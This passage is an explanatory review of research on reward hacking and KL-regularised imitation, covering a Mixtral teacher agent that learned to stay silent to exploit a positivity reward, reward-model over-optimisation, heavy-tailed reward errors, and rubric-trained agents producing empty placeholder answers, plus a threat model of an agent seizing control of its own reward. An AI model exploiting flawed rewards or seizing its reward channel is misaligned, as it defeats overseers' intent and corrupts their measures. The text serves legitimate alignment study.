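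In the first maze, every regret-based method tested worked when 1% of levels were exceptions. The most powerful version, which could also edit levels and was given the best possible score on each, worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. When the same method estimated the best score from the agent's own results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys maze. Agents there rarely scored well on the exceptional levels by chance, so the method underestimated how far their scores fell below the best possible.

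According to Shah and colleagues, the developers of MEDAL-ADR suggested a similar remedy for the bad guide: training the agent with a wider range of partners. This should be fairly easy in a game with spheres, because engineers can write a bot that goes the wrong way and the reward for each visit is always correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise assume that designers can train the agent in exceptional situations and have a reliable reward there. A simulator might let a car practise with burst tyres, but a reward learned from human driving may not be reliable in that situation.

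## A language model that learned to stay silent

Engineers who do not fully trust a reward can penalise the agent for departing from a model that imitates people, or cap how far it can depart. They hope this will keep the agent from doing anything a person would never do, even if the reward is wrong in some strange situation. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that this protection weakens in new situations. They prove a theorem about an ideal imitator and then demonstrate a milder form of the problem in a language model that learned to play a teacher by saying nothing.

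### A doubt that data cannot remove

The theory uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer could carry out in full. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might describe how people act. Each program starts with a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. Programs lose weight when they predict people's recorded actions badly, and the imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

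Suppose one program describes human driving very well. A second program makes the same predictions until a sinkhole first opens in the road, then predicts whatever actions would earn the agent the most reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program starts with 2^−20 of the first's weight, or about a millionth. If no recording contains a sinkhole, both programs predict every recorded action equally well, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.

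Every program has a rival like this. So when a sinkhole does open, the imitator assigns at least about a millionth of its total weight to reward-maximising behaviour, even if no person would ever behave that way.

An agent can exploit this doubt while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator small. Suppose the agent always takes the reward-maximising action, and all the other programs give that action a probability of 0.001 at each step. The table shows the resulting divergence.

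| Step after the sinkhole | Imitator's probability for the action | Cost in nats | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 0.20% | 6.24 | 13.15 |
| 3 | 48.9% | 0.72 | 13.86 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 13.86 |

The imitator treats the agent's earlier actions as if a person had taken them, so each strange action is evidence for the rival programs. By the fourth step it predicts more of the same, and further strange actions add almost nothing to the agent's measured divergence from the imitator. The total never exceeds 20 bits, or 20 · ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, however long the episode lasts. Over 1,000 steps that averages 0.014 nats per step, which would look like very close imitation.

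### The theorem

The general result concerns any event E that happens for the first time at time t. Let U be the utility function, meaning the score the agent maximises, and let ξ be the imitator. For any target v below the best achievable score, there is a policy π that scores more than v in expectation and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)) + d

K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and x is the history so far. The first two terms cover the instructions for calculating the score and recognising the event. The third covers a number that determines when the program stops searching for a better policy. The constant d covers the remaining code, such as the search itself, and does not depend on the event, the time or the length of the episode.

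(The published formula divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, 20 bits would then give a limit of 28.9 nats. The proof supports the lower figure of 13.9, so the published limit is still true but looser than it needs to be.)

The proof follows the sinkhole example:

1. Take every program the imitator considers and build a rival that switches to a high-scoring policy once E has happened. This adds at most Δ bits.
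2. Before E, each rival makes the same predictions as its original, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
3. After E, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.
4. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then at most Δ · ln 2 for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

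Until something new happens, the agent can copy the imitator exactly, which uses none of its KL budget. It can then use the whole budget to pursue the reward.

The theorem is a concern if a policy can score highly and still behave badly. Cohen and colleagues assume this can happen because a designer's reward usually leaves something out. In their main example, an agent can permanently get nearly maximal reward only by taking control of how people reward it. The theorem shows that a policy that does this may fit within the budget, but not that training would find it.

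The figure of 20 bits is also only an illustration. It is less than three characters of text, and a program that searches for a good policy would probably be much longer. The theorem shows that the limit does not grow with the length of the episode and barely grows with the amount of data, but it does not by itself show that a budget of 14 nats is dangerous, because a 1,000-bit program would raise the limit to 693 nats.

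Capping the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a cap of 0.01, an agent could give a 1% probability to something no person would ever do, even if its imitator copied people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a cap, an agent makes only reward-maximising actions more likely. A finite KL(agent‖imitator) at least prevents the agent from doing anything to which the imitator gives zero probability.

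### Why more data helps so slowly

More recordings make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but the number of recordings is not a term in the limit. It affects the limit only because more recordings leave fewer simple events unrecorded. Once the recordings include a few sinkholes, the rival program needs a more complicated trigger, such as a sinkhole during a snowstorm, and K(E) rises.

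Cohen and colleagues compare this with a person's life. A baby in its second month experiences something simple for the first time almost every day. An adult probably experienced something new in the past month too, but it would take a little longer to describe.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For example, it eventually grows more slowly than log₂(log₂ t), which rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 as t goes from a million to a trillion. The proof counts the arrival of each time step as a new event. Some of these events have very short descriptions, such as "the trillionth step", although a typical number of that size takes about 40 bits to write down.

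A clock reading is an artificial trigger, and a real imitator might not doubt its predictions because of a round number. For a practical comparison, the paper uses self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions no matter how much driving their developers record.

### A teacher with a KL budget

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time. Its developers had trained this version only to predict text.

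The language model Mixtral played the student in a written conversation, and the agent played the teacher. The agent also used Mixtral, with a single trained layer that adjusted the probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Each time the student finished a reply, another model rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens. Positive replies may be a sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but few people would want a teacher to aim only for them.

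Engineers usually charge a language model a fixed price for each nat of divergence. Cohen and colleagues tried this first. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer had much effect, and when they raised the price, the agent did not learn anything useful. They therefore gave it a fixed budget for the whole conversation, which worked as follows:

1. The network chose what share of the remaining budget to spend on the next token and how to change Mixtral's probabilities.
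2. The program blended the changed probabilities with Mixtral's own until the KL divergence for that token matched the chosen amount, or came as close as it could.
3. After the agent picked a token, the program subtracted ln(agent's probability / Mixtral's probability) from the budget.

The budget started at zero and rose to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. The researchers ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable in a study of what well-trained agents do, but the remaining six agents are too few to tell how often training produces this kind of strategy.

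### What the agent learned

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so the remaining empty replies used little of the budget.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, less than a positive reply. But the agent received a reward for every reply, and empty ones take up very little space. It could therefore make up for the lower score by collecting it more often, as with the imitation rewards that favour wandering. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 50 tokens and earns a full point, while an empty one takes 8 tokens. A 256-token conversation has room for about 5 friendly exchanges, worth 5 points, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing,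 which made room for more replies.

A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change in spacing or ensure that every reply was empty. The agent still used almost all of the 10 nats to move the conversation towards silence, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each teacher, with 95% margins of error of 2 to 5 percentage points.

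| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

Training on the reward therefore made the teacher worse than the model it started from, and a larger budget made it worse still. The judge was a language model rather than a group of human teachers, but few people would probably prefer the silent teacher.

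A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that its imitator would do in one conversation out of e^10, or about 22,000. With 20 nats, the figure is one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but was more than 10 nats away from the people who wrote that data. This is a guess, because nobody can measure the divergence from those people.

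The researchers also trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens without increasing the divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often, although the lower average might be expected to make both behave more like Mixtral. Once an agent has started a pattern, continuing it adds little divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers look at the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

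### What remains untested

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple behaviour that people would rarely show, while incurring only a small penalty. The theorem also assumes that high-scoring behaviour is generally simple, which the experiment does not confirm. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the maximum reward here, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the high reward is not what makes it simple.

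The experiment also involved no unprecedented event and no disaster. The agent, playing a teacher, practised the same kind of conversation throughout training and became rude without anything new happening first. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the researchers consider both it and their training method too weak to produce the exact failure in the theorem.

Cohen and colleagues published the work at a conference on uncertainty in AI in July 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model. A larger base model might give silent teachers a lower probability, which would increase the penalty for silence, but a better training method might also find ways to exploit the reward that incur a smaller penalty.

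*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests a related question on a much smaller scale, using language models trained from scratch on puzzle games played by a Bayesian player. This setup makes it possible to calculate the best decision exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged as often as the player did. Reinforcement learning turned this hedging into firmer decisions, usually better ones, because the reward was for solving the puzzle. But it could reinforce only actions that the models already tried. This limits the theorem in practice, because an agent may never try a strange strategy that fits within its budget. Silence was probably easy to find, since a single empty reply is not very unusual.

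In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which small changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it. The commenter suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal in summary as well as token by token. A summary such as "the teacher ignores the student" would stand out even if each empty line drew only a small penalty, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

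### When the imitator is too sure

The theorem concerns an imitator that stays uncertain in new situations. Neural networks can instead become more certain there, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found with simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their imitators output a bell curve over possible movements. In a task where a robot hand had to open a door, the curve's variance was fairly small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where the imitator had no data.

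For two bell curves with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, where the zeros mark the imitator,

KL(agent‖imitator) = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the agent's average steering angle differs from the imitator's by 1 degree, and the agent's standard deviation is 1 degree. If the imitator's standard deviation is also 1 degree, the divergence is 0.5. If the imitator's standard deviation is 0.1 degrees, the divergence is about 97, and at 0.01 degrees it is nearly 10,000. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and pulls the agent towards a movement that is essentially arbitrary. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable.

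Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still guides the agent poorly because the variance does not grow where the imitator has less data. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases away from its data. The penalty therefore weakens in unfamiliar situations, and the agent can follow the task reward. Their method worked considerably better than earlier ones on several walking and hand-control tasks.

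Cohen and colleagues would see danger in the same relaxation, because it gives the agent more freedom where people have provided the least guidance. A loose penalty lets the agent discover how to open a door, which is useful if the reward for doing so is correct everywhere. But if engineers added the penalty because they do not trust the reward, loosening it removes the protection in the situations where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

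### Why staying close to people works in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy agents described at the start use the same kind of penalty, and it helped them play well with human partners.

For a single decision with a fixed penalty λ, the best policy follows a simple rule:

agent's probability ∝ imitator's probability × e^(value/λ)

Suppose people keep an alliance 90% of the time and betray it 10% of the time, and λ is 0.1. If betrayal is worth 0.1 points more than loyalty, the agent betrays its ally about 23% of the time. The extra reward makes it betray more often than people do, but it still usually stays loyal because people usually do.

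The same rule explains how a large reward can overwhelm a fixed penalty. Suppose the imitator gives a bizarre move a probability of one in a million, but the reward wrongly rates it 2 points above every other move. The agent then chooses it 99.8% of the time, because the reward multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 485 million. Diplomacy avoids this problem because the game's rules determine the score, so there is no faulty reward to exploit. An agent also needs its human partners to cooperate, which makes predictable play valuable in itself. The success of these agents is good evidence that the penalty works when the reward is sound and human games are plentiful, but weak evidence about how it would work in an emergency with a doubtful reward.

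### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which asks a person for help when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues had designed it for *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, and it chooses each action in four steps:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by how plausible they are, given the actions she has chosen herself.
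2. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose a tyre bursts and three models remain, with weights of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01.

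| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.549 | 0.1 |
| Steer only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.443 | 0.1 |
| Accelerate | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.8 |

The ordinary imitator gives acceleration a probability of 0.8% because of one implausible model, and an agent with a faulty reward could exploit that. The pessimistic imitator rules out acceleration because at least one plausible model rules it out, but it also asks for help 80% of the time.

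The guarantee depends on the pessimistic imitator keeping the demonstrator's true policy among its models. If α is less than δ times that policy's initial weight, the imitator keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. KL(agent‖demonstrator) is therefore at most KL(agent‖imitator), so any agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Both the imitator and such an agent give zero probability to any action the demonstrator would never take.

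The drawback is that someone has to answer the imitator's requests. The theory guarantees that the cube of the probability of asking, summed over all steps, is finite. The imitator therefore cannot keep asking 1% of the time indefinitely, but it may never stop completely. For example, the guarantee allows it to ask with probability 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

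Cohen and colleagues tested a toy version with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three picky clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes, and one who always insists on a Michelin star leaves after a single bad choice. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients requested a restaurant in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of its decisions.

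That result is encouraging, but the list of models included the correct one and was short enough for a computer to check. There is no practical version for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, might be a step towards one. But they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant way the demonstrator might behave. If all the models make the same mistake, they will agree and the agent will not ask for help.

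The guarantee also does not cover the demonstrator's own mistakes. Help may come too late after a burst tyre, or when many cars request it at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

The main objection on LessWrong was that keeping an agent's behaviour close to that of people stops being useful once somebody wants it to do things people cannot. Another commenter argued that people can often recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they cannot imagine the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat better than human but not the best possible. Whether this limit is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake in the reward could do.

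### An agent with little left to gain

A later design lets the agent maximise its reward almost all the time and makes it cautious in another way. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts with the belief that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour is safe. It expects that a new scheme could raise its reward only slightly but might lower it as far as −L.

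The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. Suppose that plan leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of −L forever. If L = 99, a 2% chance of the bad outcome is enough for the agent to hand over control, because 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that it will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of event, such as sending an email to a government office, unless a mentor has already done so. A simple new event makes this agent uncertain about its own plans, so it defers to a mentor, whereas in the earlier theorem such an event lets the agent exploit the imitator's uncertainty.

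The agent must also let a mentor take over at random so that it can learn from them. Under the proof's schedule, these periods become rarer only slowly. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and 26% around the billionth. Engineers might be able to use a more practical schedule, but the agent also relies on an ideal form of prediction that no computer can run.

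### Acting cautiously when uncertain

Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, takes a more practical approach to the same problem. He argues that agents will inevitably meet situations outside their training data, and that in some of them even a very clever agent could not work out what to do. For example, a robot learns to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. He wants agents to detect such situations and then ask for help or do something safe.

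Plaut and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun, where agents had learned to run to the end of the level and ignored the coin once it moved. Their agent could ask a mentor to take over for the rest of a level. It did fairly well when it asked for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability. It also did fairly well when it asked at random at each step, which makes help more likely the longer a level lasts. Several more sophisticated methods, including an ensemble, did no better than deciding at random before the level began whether to ask. This is a bad sign for approximating a pessimistic imitator with an ensemble, although the two methods are not the same. Plaut adds that asking at random at each step works in CoinRun only because heading for the wall first does no harm.

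Language models carry some useful information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from 5 datasets. Chat models tended to put higher probabilities on correct answers, although an answer given 90% was not necessarily right 90% of the time. The link between probability and correctness was stronger in more capable models. Further training after the prediction stage therefore seems to distort the information without destroying it.

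In one study, twelve language models attempted 144 simulated tasks with tools, with and without being told that they could quit. Another model rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Briefly telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Detailed instructions to quit when they could not rule out harm, or lacked information needed to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The study did not test whether a general instruction to be careful would have worked as well.

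Plaut and his colleagues also prove that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. If one door leads to a good outcome forever and another to a bad one, for example, the agent cannot learn which is which by trying them, so it needs a mentor or some other source of information. The proof requires the agent to measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and it assumes that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones.

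One objection is that an agent with bad aims would pretend to be certain. Plaut replies that he wants to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, so that they have a reason to ask for help. He does not intend to use those requests to catch agents with bad aims after training.

If no mentor is available, the agent can fall back on a safe policy that earns nothing. Another of his results shows that it can then gradually learn how far to trust its usual policy, provided rewards do not drop suddenly between similar situations. But this assumes a safe fallback exists. Quitting a computer task usually does little harm, but if a car's tyre bursts at motorway speed, taking no action could be as dangerous as taking the wrong one.

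## Optimising a learned model of human judgement

The silent teacher's reward measured only how positive the replies were. Engineers can get a better reward by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training a reward model on their choices. This works well for ordinary answers, but an agent that optimises the reward model's score hard enough can still give answers that people would reject.

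A reward model is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model more. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change them. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "good" in any absolute sense.

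### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. The answers in these comparisons come from the same source as the training answers, but an optimised agent gives different ones.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is useless but contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above everything else. About 0.02% of test pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers test accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The program therefore keeps a useless answer whenever any of the n contains the phrase. The KL divergence of the selected answers from the original language model is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

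| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence in nats | Chance of a useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% |

A reinforcement-learning agent could use the phrase in every answer at a divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. If the phrase were ten times rarer, the divergence would be only 2.3 nats higher.

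A reward model can have a very low training error while the agent that maximises it has high regret, because training error is an average over the answers in the data, while regret depends on the answers that the optimised agent gives. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that an agent trained on the reward that best fits the comparisons can fail, while one trained on a more pessimistic reward succeeds if the data cover the right behaviour.

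### A large model in place of people

Measuring this failure with people is expensive, because somebody has to judge new answers at every stage of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" model, and the researchers treated its score as the true reward.
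2. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Training on a learned reward past that turning point is called over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

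Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β). With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25. Reaching it means taking the best of about 1,400 answers. Under the formula, the gain falls to zero at 25 nats, though reaching that point would mean taking the best of about 200 billion answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is βd.

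Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris. Its proxy score was much higher, but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Scores for a single question vary a lot, so the curves average over many questions. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, most of whom would prefer the sponge.

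### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold score. Answers with higher proxy scores are therefore still better on average, though by half as much as their proxy scores suggest.

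Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. An optimised agent then writes answers so long that the extra length stops improving them. The researchers had seen agents do this in other experiments, but they did not test directly whether it caused the fall in these curves.

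### What delays the peak

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same across sizes while β fell steadily. Even a small fall in β can matter a lot. With α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there from 0.90 to 1.55. (These coefficients are also invented.)

More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount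 of training data. Held-out tests are therefore still useful for comparing similar models, even if they can't show how far it is safe to optimise one.

In a comparison of only two sizes, the larger language model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement-learning objective had about the same effect as stopping earlier. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

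Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, yet its gold score peaked higher.

Engineers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. If they do this k times at equally spaced distances, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. With β = 0.15 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 2.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and must fail when the rounds become very short.

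Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the same problem occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

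### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They reason that the comparisons tell an agent about only a limited number of possible answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so comparing many more answers raises the best one only slightly. In this theory, the KL budget should grow with ln M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

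The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(ln M) fit clearly better than ln M only with the larger proxies. As M increases from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) rises by only 40%.

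The formula describes the best achievable gain but does not explain why the gold score falls. The proof uses an ideal reward model, whose scores are the best estimates the data allow. With that model, a larger budget could stop helping an agent but would never make it worse. Aouad and colleagues have also not tested the formula with human choices or by training an agent.

### Rare but enormous errors

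In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can protect against a faulty reward. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the error. Whether the penalty can protect depends largely on how rare very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows.

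Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ under the original language model, and the agent raises it to 10/t while keeping everything else in proportion. The average error then rises by at least about 10 points, because answers with errors above t contribute at least 10/t × t = 10 to the average. The table shows the resulting KL divergence and compares it with that for a light-tailed error, whose probability of exceeding t is e^−t.

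| Error threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the agent gets the extra reward at almost no divergence. In the last row, it behaves like the original model except in one answer in a million, which the reward model overrates by more than 10 million points. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy earns arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, its average barely changes at such a small divergence, so the agent is no better than the model it started from. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows a harmful policy at low divergence, but there the cause is the imitator's uncertainty about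 what people would do.

This proves that bad policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the first row, the original model gives such an answer only once in a billion attempts, so an agent that learns by trial and error would probably never find one unless some less extreme error led it there.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker.

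One study tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. It examined the scores that two open models gave to 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Both models had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve, which suggests light tails, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

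A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that scored more than modestly above average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write the best one. An agent that used that sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise its average score by less than 0.03. Choosing high-scoring ordinary answers would raise the score far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it does not rule out a much worse exploit.

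If errors are light-tailed, why did Gao and colleagues see the gold score fall? Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. For example, suppose V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores unusually good and unusually bad answers perfectly, but for middling ones, with V between −1 and 1, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 6, lucky middling ones outnumber excellent ones by about a million to one. Raising the threshold further leaves true quality stuck near 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a slightly better answer needs slightly less luck. In either case, quality stops improving.)

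A limit on the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce a new error. A stock-trading agent whose reward stops falling once losses reach a fixed amount has no reason to avoid losing far more than that. If the trader's real aim includes surviving a market crash, the limit removes the information about large losses that the agent most needs.

### The same fall with rubrics

Many recent systems replace the single learned score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that agents over-optimise these rewards too.

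They trained Qwen3 models on medical or science questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the agent on different questions with different rubrics. Both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, too much to use for the reward.

On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Late in training, the agents' reward on their training questions averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science, so the decline was not visible in the reward.

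By then, the agent's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Such answers can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" for any question. The stronger judge may also make mistakes, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could, so the examples of empty answers are important evidence.

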